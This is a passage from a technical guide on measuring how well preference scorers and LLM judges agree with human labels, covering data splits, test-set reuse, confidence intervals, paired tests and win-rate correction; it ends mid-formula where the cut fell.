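Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether stronger preferences are easier to reproduce. They hid one annotator's vote, averaged the strength of the other votes, and checked whether the hidden vote favoured the same response. They used only cases where the other annotators agreed on the better response, and set three strength ranges in advance.

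| Average strength of the other votes | Hidden votes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 1.5) | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Middle (between 1.5 and 2.5) | 1,864 | 100% |
| High (2.5 to 3) | 2,065 | 100% |

The two figures of 100% result from how Nvidia cleaned the data. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five votes per pair and kept the three that agreed most. They discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. If two of those three annotators gave a 2, a third who favoured the first response would have given −1 or lower, at least three points away, so the pair would have been discarded.

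The same arithmetic rules out disagreement for every combination in the middle and high ranges. Disagreement is possible only if two people slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers the other, so all 118 hidden votes that disagreed must have come from such pairs.

The audit therefore shows that some slight preferences reverse, but it doesn't show how often strong ones would reverse in unfiltered data. Even the 96% is too high as a general estimate, because Khorasani and colleagues counted only cases where the other annotators agreed, and Nvidia had already removed many disagreements.

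Agreement between annotators on HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia collection, was much higher after filtering. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.389 when all three to five votes on each pair are counted, while Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for the filtered release. A builder who tests on a filtered collection should expect lower agreement on ordinary pairs.

Annotators may also interpret the strength labels differently. In HelpSteer3, annotators from one company labelled the general, science and coding pairs, and their overall preferences clustered around "better". Annotators from another company labelled the multilingual pairs, and their preferences clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

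### Whether to leave near-ties out

Leaving near-ties out makes real improvements easier to detect. Suppose a revision raises agreement by 5 points on the 140 clear pairs and doesn't change it on the 60 near-ties. The gain on the clear pairs is about 1.4 standard errors. On all 200 pairs, the gain is only 3.5 points, or about 1.1 standard errors, even though the sample is larger.

But near-ties will also turn up when the scorer is in use. If it always prefers the longer of two equally good responses, a test without near-ties could miss the habit. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tests for a similar bias using pairs with the same content, where only one response displays a feature such as a citation. A tie is the right verdict on these pairs, but on a pair with a moderate difference in quality, it means that the judge has missed the difference. Brocai and Becker point out that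 close pairs also matter more as models improve, because developers increasingly need to compare models of similar quality. Ties are also a problem when choosing the best of many responses, since several may share the top score.

Excluding near-ties also raises the best possible agreement, which in the example is 78% on all pairs and 90% on clear ones. The library's agreement rises from 68% to 76%, but its gap from the best possible agreement grows from 10 points to 14.

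It is better to keep the near-ties and report them separately. For the version of the library that calls 40 ties, the results might look like this, if it matches half of the near-tie labels when it picks a side:

| Human preference | Pairs | Library matches the label | Library picks the other response | Library calls a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 140 | 98 | 26 | 16 |
| Near-tie | 60 | 18 | 18 | 24 |

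Readers can calculate agreement under whichever rule suits their purpose. For example, counting the library's ties as half a match gives 75.7% on clear pairs and 68% overall, the same as when the library always picked a side. With strength ratings, the builder could split the clear pairs into slight, moderate and strong preferences.

The builder should decide what counts as a near-tie before scoring the test set, using only the human labels. Otherwise agreement can rise without any change to the library, as it can when the builder switches labels after reading the errors. Dropping ten of the library's 34 errors on clear pairs as too close to call would raise agreement on those pairs from 75.7% (106/140) to 81.5% (106/130).

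## Splitting the labelled pairs and choosing revisions

The builder should also decide which pairs go into which set before reading any of the scorer's errors. In the invented example, the builder read the errors on 200 refinement pairs and then collected 200 new pairs, but had no separate pairs for deciding which revisions to keep. With a validation set, the work goes in this order:

1. Put related pairs into groups, and divide the groups at random between the refinement, validation and test sets.
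2. Run the scorer on the refinement set, read its errors and write revisions.
3. Score the revisions on the validation set and keep or drop them according to the result, without reading the validation errors. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as necessary.
4. Freeze everything that can change a verdict, including the rules, weights, prompt, tie threshold and the version of any language model.
5. Score the test set once and report the result, whatever it is.

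If the builder reads a validation error and writes a rule for it, that pair belongs in the refinement set from then on. Splitting the pairs after reading them doesn't work, because the builder can't forget the ones that end up in the test set.

The refinement set needs only as many pairs as the builder will read. Extra labels are more useful in the other two sets, where they reduce sampling error. *Validate Evaluator* (skills.sh, 2026), a set of instructions for checking LLM judges, puts 40–45% of the labels in each of the test and development sets. The builder revises the judge until it passes more than 90% of the good outputs in the development set and fails more than 90% of the bad ones, then runs it once on the test set. If the builder reads the development errors while revising, that set is being used for refinement, and no separate set is left for choosing between versions.

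The instructions suggest about 100 labelled outputs, half of them good, so the test set has only 20 to 22 of each kind. A judge that recognises 80% of good outputs in the long run would recognise at least 20 out of 22 about 15% of the time.

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* describes no separate test set for Honeycomb's judge, so the judge's agreement of more than 90% comes from the refinement loop. After the first two rounds, the guide's author tends to search for more examples of errors already found. This works well for building a refinement set, but the test set should be a random sample of the pairs the scorer will judge in use.

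### What must stay in one set

If 400 pairs come from 80 prompts, five per prompt, and the builder randomly assigns half the pairs to the refinement set, about 94% of the other pairs will share a prompt with at least one refinement pair. A bonus for mentioning a cast-iron pan could then raise agreement on both halves because both contain the same recipe request, and still be useless for other prompts.

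To prevent this, the builder can link any two pairs that share a prompt, a source document or a nearly identical response, and put each linked group entirely in one set. Source documents matter because answers to different questions about one article can share facts and mistakes. Near-duplicate responses are common when one model answers the same prompt several times. Stock phrases such as a standard refusal shouldn't count as links, or most of the dataset could end up in a single group.

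OpenAI took similar precautions with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and kept each user's prompts in the same set. Their annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled these pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because pairs from the same prompt were closely related.

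### When to hold out people or models

If the scorer has to predict the preferences of people who didn't label the refinement set, the test set should contain only labels from such people. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators whose labels they had trained on, and 69.6% of choices by annotators in the held-out group.

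A loss of about three points is small, but OpenAI had selected all these annotators the same way and given them the same instructions. The reward models were also neural networks trained on many people's choices. A scorer refined on a single expert's labels could lose more.

If the scorer will later judge models that do not exist yet, the builder should hold out a response model, which means excluding every pair that contains one of its responses from the refinement set. With six models and equal numbers of each pairing, holding out one model removes a third of the pairs, and holding out two removes 60%.

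Holding out both prompts and annotators wastes even more labels. If each pair has one label and the builder sets aside a fifth of the prompts and a fifth of the annotators, only 4% of the labels combine a new prompt with a new annotator. Another 64% combine an old prompt with an old annotator and can be used for refinement. The remaining 32% mix old and new, so they belong in neither set. With a few hundred labels, it is usually better to hold out prompts in the main test and check new annotators on a small separate sample.

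### Deciding whether to keep a revision

Before looking at any score, the builder can check whether the revision can be stated without referring to a particular pair. A bonus for "cast-iron" fails this check, while a preference for recipes that list the necessary equipment passes. Passing isn't strong evidence that a revision will generalize, since Mitra and Mahmud's request for general rules did not prevent overfitting.

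The builder should also count how many different pairs the revision affects and how many prompts they come from. This needs no labels, so the builder can run the old and new versions on thousands of unlabelled pairs. A rule that changes one verdict in 500 will probably change none in a validation set of 100, in which case the validation score can't show whether the rule helps. The builder can then ask people to label about 30 of the unlabelled pairs on which the two versions disagree. Labels on other pairs wouldn't help compare the versions, because both give the same verdict there. The 30 labels would show which version is better, but not how often either agrees with people overall.

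On the validation set, the builder should count the verdicts that the revision fixes and breaks, and not just the change in agreement. Three fixes with nothing broken and 18 fixes with 15 broken both gain three pairs, but the second result is much weaker evidence. A useful comparison is the chance of getting at least as many fixes if every changed verdict were a coin flip:

| Verdicts fixed | Verdicts broken | Chance of at least this many fixes |
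|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3 | 36% |
| 8 | 2 | 5.5% |
| 18 | 12 | 18% |

The last row shows the refined library's result on the 200 new pairs. At the same rates, a library would need about 1,000 validation pairs, with about 150 changed verdicts among them, to have an 80% chance of a figure below 5% in the last column.

Few builders have that many pairs. With 100 or 200 pairs, a validation set can expose revisions that do serious damage and confirm large improvements, but most results will be unclear. When a result is unclear, the builder should keep the old version, especially after the first round, when most of Hu and Tang's rewrites brought no improvement. Testing related revisions together also helps, because a batch changes more verdicts than a single revision.

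Choosing by validation score works reasonably well in ordinary machine learning. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed seven collections of experiments in which researchers had tuned the settings of machine-learning models. They looked for runs whose final settings did worse on the test set than earlier settings they had replaced. Among runs where tuning had improved test performance at some point, about 60% showed no such loss, but about 10% ended with settings worse than the initial ones. Results varied widely between collections, and in two of them more than half the runs showed some loss.

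Schneider and colleagues point out that a validation score only has to rank the candidates correctly, so it can be several points too high for all of them and still lead to the right choice. Because the score may be too high, the builder shouldn't report the winner's validation score as the winner's agreement with people.

### Stopping criteria from becoming too specific

An automated loop can produce many narrow criteria before anyone reads them. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, face this problem in recursive rubric decomposition, which writes a separate rubric for each prompt:

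1. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. One filter removes criteria that favour a weaker model's responses over a stronger model's. Another removes criteria that overlap with or contradict others.
4. The splitting and filtering continue until the number of rejected proposals passes a limit, which Shen and colleagues set at 15.

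On JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. The model may keep looking for differences after it has found the important ones. If six of the eight responses give clear instructions, it has to find something else to separate those six, and may pick a stylistic quirk of one response. Shen and colleagues call this over-decomposition and use two safeguards against it. The overlap filter stops reworded versions of one criterion from accumulating, and the limit on rejections ends the process once the model is producing few new ideas.

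These safeguards limit the number of criteria, but they don't directly test whether a criterion fits only the sampled responses. A criterion based on a quirk of those responses would pass the overlap filter if no other criterion covered the same quirk. A more direct test would be to apply the finished rubric to new responses to the same prompt and remove criteria that no longer help predict preferences.

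The evidence for the limit of 15 is weak. With GPT-4o as the judge and equal weights, accuracy on JudgeBench was 68.6%, 67.4%, 70.0% and 66.3% at limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20. The drop at 20 could be due to over-decomposition, but each figure comes from 350 pairs and has a standard error of about 2.5 points. With weights that count correlated criteria less, accuracy was almost the same at 15 and 20 (73.3% and 73.1%). If Shen and colleagues chose 15 because of these results, their main JudgeBench figure is slightly inflated. Their result on about 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena is better evidence, since they did not compare limits there. GPT-4o's accuracy on those preferences rose from 67.1% without a rubric to 73.7% with one.

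### Cross-validation for small sets

Splitting 60 or 100 labelled pairs into three sets leaves too few in each. Using a separate set to choose between revisions can even lead to worse choices. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Lévesque tuned models on 118 datasets and found that reserving extra data for the final choice made the chosen models worse.

Cross-validation lets every pair serve for both refinement and testing, but never for the same scorer:

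1. Divide the groups of related pairs into five parts, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside. Starting from the unrefined scorer, run the whole refinement loop on the other four, including the choice between versions and the tie threshold.
3. Score the result on the fold that was set aside, then discard that scorer and everything learned while making it.
4. Do the same for each of the other folds, and average the five scores.
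5. Run the loop once more on all the pairs to produce the scorer for use.

The average estimates how well this refinement procedure works with 80% of the pairs. The final scorer uses all of them, so the estimate is likely to be slightly low. With an LLM judge, 100 pairs and five rounds per fold, the procedure takes about 2,000 judgements before the final run.

Averaging the scorer's agreement over five folds doesn't remove the inflation if the scorer was refined once on all the pairs. For the library in the example, the average is again 82.5%, because the folds together are the refinement set. Refitting the weights in each fold doesn't help either, since the builder wrote the rules after reading every pair. Dwork and colleagues make a similar point about choosing variables and then testing the resulting model on the same data, a problem that cross-validation does not correct.

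For this reason, a person who has read all the pairs can't cross-validate their own refinement. If the cast-iron pair is in the held-out fold, the builder still remembers it and may write a rule about kitchen equipment after reading another recipe. Trying to ignore the memory isn't enough, because nobody can tell which ideas came from it. Five people could each refine the scorer on a different four fifths of the pairs, but that would be expensive and would measure the average result of five builders.

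A loop like the one Shahidi and colleagues automated at Meta suits cross-validation because a language model can start each fold with an empty context. The loop's instructions must not have been tuned on the same pairs. For a scorer refined by hand, labelling more pairs and keeping them for the test is simpler than cross-validation.

### How repeated looks use up a test set

Suppose the library scores 68% on the test set, then 71% after the builder adds three rules. A builder who keeps the rules because of that gain has used the test set as a validation set. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a test set can "never be a true test set again" once information from it has leaked to the modeller.

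The size of the error depends on how the builder uses each score. If the builder chooses k scorers before seeing any scores, the largest error among their scores grows roughly with √(ln k / n), where n is the number of pairs. If each new scorer can depend on earlier scores, the worst-case error grows with √(k/n), which rises much faster as k increases.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how to reach this worst case without looking at the pairs at all. Submit k lists of random guesses, keep the lists that match at least half the labels, and let them vote on each pair. Each list that survives matches slightly more than half the labels by luck, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The expected score is about Φ(0.56√(k/n)), although true agreement is still 50%:

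| Scores seen | 50 pairs | 200 pairs | 500 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 57% | 54% | 51% |
| 100 | 79% | 66% | 60% | 52% |

Honest builders don't submit random guesses, but they do something very similar if they score each rule in a pattern library separately on the test set, keep the rules that match more than half the labels, and add them together.

Even a large holdout set can overstate accuracy when someone also uses it to choose changes to a model. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 variables, none of which had any connection to the labels. The analyst kept variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined the best 500 into a classifier. It was right more than 63% of the time on both sets and 50% on new data.

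### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which controls what the analyst learns from the holdout set. For a preference scorer, it would work like this:

1. The builder submits a scorer, and the program calculates its agreement on the refinement set and on the holdout set.
2. The program compares the gap between these figures with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding random noise to the threshold.
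3. If the gap is smaller, the program reports the agreement on the refinement set. The builder learns only that the two figures are close.
4. If the gap is larger, the program reports the holdout agreement with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

If a version scores 70% on the refinement set and 68% on the holdout, the program would most likely report 70%. The refined library scores 82.5% and 68%, so the program would report a figure near 68% and deduct from the budget. In the simulation with meaningless variables, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.

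The method is poorly suited to refining a scorer by hand. Revising a scorer after reading its errors usually opens a large gap between its agreement on the two sets, so nearly every submission would use some of the budget. The formal guarantee also needs far more data than most builders have. To keep estimation errors below 10 points with 95% confidence, for 20 submissions and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.1 million holdout pairs. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the theorem's settings for direct use, and their simulation used looser ones, but it still had 10,000 holdout examples.

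### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. It reports a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best one so far:

1. Choose a step size, for example 5 points, and record the first scorer's agreement as the best score.
2. Calculate the next scorer's agreement on the holdout set.
3. If it beats the best score by more than the step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step, report it and record it as the new best.
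4. Otherwise, report the old best score again.

If the best score is 65% and a new version gets 67%, the builder still sees 65%. If the next version gets 71.5%, the builder sees 70%. The builder never sees small differences, which are mostly luck, and each success raises the standard for the next submission.

Since the right step size is hard to guess, Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. A submission has to beat the best score by one standard error of the difference between the two. On preference pairs, this becomes a simple rule:

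fixes − breaks > √(fixes + breaks)

With 18 fixes and 12 breaks, the difference is 6 and the square root of the total is about 5.5, so the Ladder would narrowly accept the revision. It would reject one with 9 fixes and 6 breaks, although the proportions are the same. Blum and Hardt describe this rule as a heuristic because it ignores how many submissions came before. The rule is convenient for a validation set, but a builder who wants stronger evidence should require a larger margin.

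In a simulation with 4,000 labels, the vote of random guesses greatly inflated the score on an ordinary leaderboard but had little effect on the Ladder's. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard. This mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm when there is little overfitting, as in that competition. With 200 pairs and 20 submissions, the Ladder's worst-case guarantee allows errors of more than 50 points whatever the step size, so a builder would have to rely on how the method performs in practice.

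### Asking only for a pass or fail

A stricter method suits small test sets better. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) uses the holdout set only to report whether a hypothesis passed. A colleague could keep the test pairs and tell the builder only whether a scorer reached, say, 72% agreement. The builder can keep submitting scorers until one passes.

This works because a series of failures gives the builder very little information. As long as every answer is "no", the next scorer submitted depends only on the refinement set and the number of failures so far, so in principle the builder could have written out the whole series before the first test. On 200 pairs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 9 points for one scorer fixed in advance, and only 11.5 points for a series of ten. If one of the ten reaches 72%, the builder can be fairly confident that that scorer's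 true agreement is above 60%.

The colleague must not reveal the score or any of the errors. A pass doesn't show how often the scorer agrees with people, so Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another small set to estimate it.

### Why large benchmarks have survived reuse

Researchers have reused the same image-recognition test sets for years, with much less damage than the worst case allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection process for two of them, gathering 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, which is much more varied and has 1,000 categories. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models stayed in almost the same order.

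Newer models gained more on the new images than on the old ones. Each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, newer models should have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder, and they could reproduce the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by choosing only the easiest images.

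Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors could check their scores on a public test set many times, but the final ranking came from a separate set used only once. The researchers compared the two rankings and found little substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) still cites both studies as surprising evidence that reusing test sets did not cause a serious problem.

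Both results are mainly about which model is better. Someone who wants to know how often a scorer agrees with people should be less reassured by a test in which the models kept their ranking but accuracy fell by 11 points.

We can also expect more trouble with 50 to 500 preference pairs, mainly because the set is so small. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that machine-learning test sets usually have at least 10,000 items. Choosing the best of 20 equally good and independent versions inflates agreement by about 0.9 points on 10,000 pairs and about 6.3 points on 200.

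Preference labels also have only two values. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that, in the worst case, the number of looks at the test set needed to inflate accuracy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. The paper's best attack on ImageNet needed 5,000 looks to gain about 3 points. With 200 two-way labels, 100 looks are enough to gain 16 points.

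Some of the protection carries over. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes part of the benchmarks' durability to the similarity between models, and successive versions of a hand-built scorer usually share most of their rules. If five equally good versions disagree with one another on 10% of pairs, choosing the one with the highest score inflates that score by about 1.2 points on 500 pairs and 3.7 on 50. Another explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that analysts who check only whether a new model clearly beats the old one already follow a procedure much like the Ladder.

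Inflated scores are more of a concern with smaller sets. In Hu and Tang's runs, selection scores were still somewhat inflated with 256 items. Schneider and colleagues cite a study by Fabris and Freitas in which gaps between validation and test scores were common on datasets of 1,000 examples or fewer.

Checking the overall score on 500 test pairs a few times will therefore probably do little harm. With 50 pairs, or once the builder has read any of the test errors, it is safer to assume that the set can no longer give an unbiased score.

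### When the test result is disappointing

If the frozen library scores 68% and the builder had hoped for 75%, 68% is still a sound estimate for that version, and the builder can report it and stop. To keep improving the library, the builder can move the test pairs into the validation or refinement set, but will then need newly labelled pairs for another final test. Pooling all the old pairs and drawing a new random test set doesn't help, because every pair in the pool has already influenced the scorer.

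*Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping several test sets when there will be several rounds, and turning each into a validation set after use. Splitting 200 pairs into two sets of 100 allows two final tests instead of one, but raises the standard error of each score from 3.3 to 4.7 points at 68% agreement.

Sometimes the builder suspects that a low score was bad luck and tests the same scorer again on 200 new pairs. The fair figure is then its agreement on all 400 pairs. Reporting the better of the two scores would add about 1.9 points on average.

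A builder who regularly receives new labels can test the current scorer on each batch before reading any of it. That first test gives a held-out result, and the batch can then go into the refinement set. Labellers should not see the scorer's outputs beforehand, because these could influence their labels.

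## Reporting held-out agreement and its uncertainty

In the invented example, the frozen library matches 136 of the 200 test labels. The builder can report this as 68% agreement, with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 61.5% to 74.5%. The 82.5% agreement on the refinement set is well above this interval. The builder should report it too, but only to show how closely the revisions fitted the pairs that prompted them.

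The usual formula breaks down on small sets. If a scorer matches 9 of 10 labels, the formula gives an interval from 71% to 109%. The Wilson interval stays between 0% and 100%. With p for the agreement rate, n for the number of pairs and z = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

This method gives 60% to 98% for 9 out of 10, and 61% to 74% for the library. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends it for right-or-wrong scores on 15 to 100 items. Arawjo also used simulations to test bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed items, and found most of them too narrow below 100 items.

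### Comparing two versions on the same pairs

The library's first version matched 130 of the same 200 labels, or 65%. The two versions' intervals overlap, but overlap is a poor way to compare the versions because their verdicts matched on 170 of the pairs.

McNemar's test uses only the 30 changed verdicts, of which 18 were improvements and 12 were losses. The chance of at least 18 improvements is 18%, by the same coin-flip calculation used for the validation results. A result of 18 losses would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided test doubles this to p ≈ 0.36, which is too high to establish the 3-point gain.

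Other versions of the test give slightly different p-values. The chi-squared statistic is (18 − 12)²/(18 + 12) = 1.2, which gives p ≈ 0.27. The mid-p version, which Arawjo recommends for small samples, counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives p ≈ 0.28. The builder should choose a version before scoring the test set.

An interval for the gain is more informative than a p-value. Its standard error is

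√(improvements + losses − (improvements − losses)²/n) / n = √(30 − 36/200)/200 ≈ 2.7 points

so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 8.4. Had the builder tested the versions on separate sets of 200 pairs, the standard error would have been 4.7 points.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) used McNemar's test to compare judge prompts on 400 pairs. It advises readers to treat a non-significant result as no evidence of an effect at that sample size, though one may still exist. A builder who compares several versions also needs to correct for every comparison made. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, corrects for all of them so that users can't correct only for the comparisons they choose to report.

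### How many pairs a comparison needs

Let g be the true gain and c the share of verdicts that change. For an 80% chance of a two-sided p-value below 0.05, the builder needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (c − g²)/g²

If 15% of verdicts change, detecting a 3-point gain with a two-sided test requires 7.85 × (0.15 − 0.0009)/0.0009 ≈ 1,300 pairs. The earlier figure of about 1,000 was for a one-sided test.

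| True gain | 10% of verdicts change | 15% change | 30% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 860 | 1,300 | 2,610 |
| 5 points | 310 | 460 | 930 |
| 8 points | 110 | 180 | 360 |

If two revisions produce the same net gain in agreement, the one that changes more verdicts is harder to confirm, because its extra improvements and losses cancel out and add only noise.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) shows that a common shortcut using online calculators gives about half the correct number of pairs. The shortcut multiplies the sample size for two independent groups by one minus the correlation between the two versions' results. Several popular calculators report the size of each group separately, so the shortcut leaves out the variation in one group. For the library, it would give about 650 pairs.

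### Pairs that share a prompt or an annotator

All these calculations assume that the pairs are independent, so they overstate the precision of the agreement estimate when several pairs share a prompt, for example when 200 pairs come from 40 prompts.

Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error. Each pair scores 1 for a match or 0 for a miss, minus the overall agreement rate. The calculation adds up these differences within each prompt, squares each prompt's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of pairs. With an agreement rate of 0.68, a prompt whose five pairs all match contributes (5 × 0.32)² = 2.56 to the sum of squares, compared with 5 × 0.32² = 0.51 if the pairs were treated as independent.

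The size of the effect depends on how similar results are within a prompt. Kotawala uses the standard formula for the design effect, which is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (average cluster size − 1) × correlation within clusters

With five pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, which raises the library's standard error from 3.3 to 4.4 points and widens its interval to about 59–77%. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

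Annotators can matter even more because each one labels so many pairs. If four people label 50 pairs each, a within-annotator correlation of 0.02 doubles the variance. Four annotators are also too few to estimate that correlation well, so the builder needs more annotators as well as more pairs.

Clustering also affects comparisons between versions. Kotawala studied neighbouring models in a ranking based on MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 exam questions. For one pair, grouping the questions into their 14 subjects raised the number of questions needed to confirm the gap between them from 432 to 13,621, because a few subjects accounted for most of the gap.

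### A judge tested on ten questions

Published results sometimes rest on very small test sets. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) describes an LLM judge for ChatInvent, an AI assistant that chemists use at AstraZeneca. Five experts and the judge rated ChatInvent's answers to 30 questions for completeness, relevance, clarity and staying within its intended scope. The researchers drew worked examples for the judge's prompt from 20 of the questions and evaluated the judge on the other 10.

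Alignment with the experts' majority vote rose from 0.800 to 0.862. The measure gives one point for an exact match and half a point for a rating one step away. With four ratings for each of ten questions, the total rose from 32 to 34.5 points out of 40. That increase could come from a net of five ratings moving one step closer to the experts' vote.

Granqvist and colleagues give no interval for either figure. If the gain came from five questions and no other question changed, McNemar's test would still give p = 0.0625, since five coin flips all land the same way one time in 16. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) reports the same problem in comparing people with AI judges on eight or fewer audio clips. Several differences that had looked significant under another method were not significant under an exact paired test, even when all the disagreements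 were in the same direction.

The ten questions were not completely new to the system either. Granqvist and colleagues had chosen Gemini 3.1 Pro over three other models partly because of its agreement with the experts on all 30 questions. The 30 also came from a pool of 100 with five phrasings of each of 20 original questions. If they had drawn and split the questions at random, about six of the ten would have been rephrasings of questions in the other set.

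The starting figure of 0.800 is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Across all 30 questions, the original judge differed from the experts on 16 of 120 ratings, always by one step, which gives an alignment of 0.93. An alignment of 0.800 on the ten evaluation questions would require all 16 disagreements to fall on those ten. More likely, the researchers scored the judge differently in the two analyses, perhaps using a single run for one and the majority of three runs for the other.

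Granqvist and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and explain that the experts' time limited the number of questions. The worked examples may well have helped, but ten questions are too few to show that they did.

The refined judge then rated ChatInvent's answers to the remaining 70 questions and marked 43% as complete. On the original 30 questions, the unrefined judge had been stricter than the experts every time they disagreed about completeness. The worked examples reduced this bias but did not remove it, so the experts would probably have marked more than 43% of the 70 answers as complete.

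### How an inflated figure spreads

A scorer's errors can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a developer uses the library to compare two models, and it prefers the first model's response in 56% of pairs. Let w be the share of pairs in which people would prefer the first model, and let a be the library's agreement with people. If the library is equally reliable whichever model people prefer, then

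observed win rate = a × w + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

and solving for w gives

w = (observed win rate + a − 1)/(2a − 1)

If a is 0.825, the refinement-set figure, the corrected win rate is 0.385/0.65, or 59%. With the held-out figure of 0.68, it is 0.24/0.36, or 67%. The inflated figure makes the library's errors seem rarer than they are, so the developer corrects too little and underestimates the first model's lead.

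The formula works only if the scorer does better than chance and always picks a winner. It also assumes the scorer agrees with people as often on these pairs as it did on the test set. This may be false when the two models are similar, because their responses will produce more near-ties. The library's 68% was an average of about 76% on clear pairs and 50% on near-ties.

The assumption of symmetric errors matters even more. Suppose the first model writes longer responses and the library favours length. The library might match 78% of the labels that favour the first model and 58% of those that favour the second. If the labels are evenly divided, average agreement is still 68%, but an observed win rate of 56% means that people prefer the first model only 39% of the time. The correction based on average agreement would wrongly indicate that people prefer the first model overall.

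Real judges make lopsided errors like this. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's choices with votes from the Arena website on responses from Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a small labelled sample, GPT-4o-mini matched 81% of the votes for Claude but 50% of those for Gemini. At those rates, if the votes were split evenly, it would pick Claude 65% of the time.

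### Correcting win rates with human labels

The more general correction uses two agreement rates. Let q₁ be the scorer's agreement when people prefer the first model, and q₀ its agreement when they prefer the second:

w = (observed win rate + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds an interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the observed win rate and the two agreement rates.

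That interval can be very wide. Suppose the library judges 1,000 pairs, and the builder estimates both rates at 68% from 100 labels each. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a 95% interval of about 46% to 87% around the corrected 67%. If the builder could safely assume that the two rates are equal, the interval would narrow to about 56% to 77%. Asking people to label 200 of the 1,000 pairs directly would give an interval of about 60% to 73% without the library.

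Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. If the judge's two agreement rates are equal, both must be at least 85%, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena votes was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. Correction can still save money if the builder reuses old labels for many comparisons, but only if the scorer's error rates stay the same across those comparisons.

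Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how a comparison can go wrong when a judge's error rates differ between models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. An LLM judge's raw verdicts put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates increased Qwen's apparent lead to 33 points.

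Prediction-powered inference avoids sharing error rates by using human labels on a random sample of the comparison itself. The estimate is

people's win rate on the labelled pairs + λ × (scorer's win rate on the unlabelled pairs − scorer's win rate on the labelled pairs)

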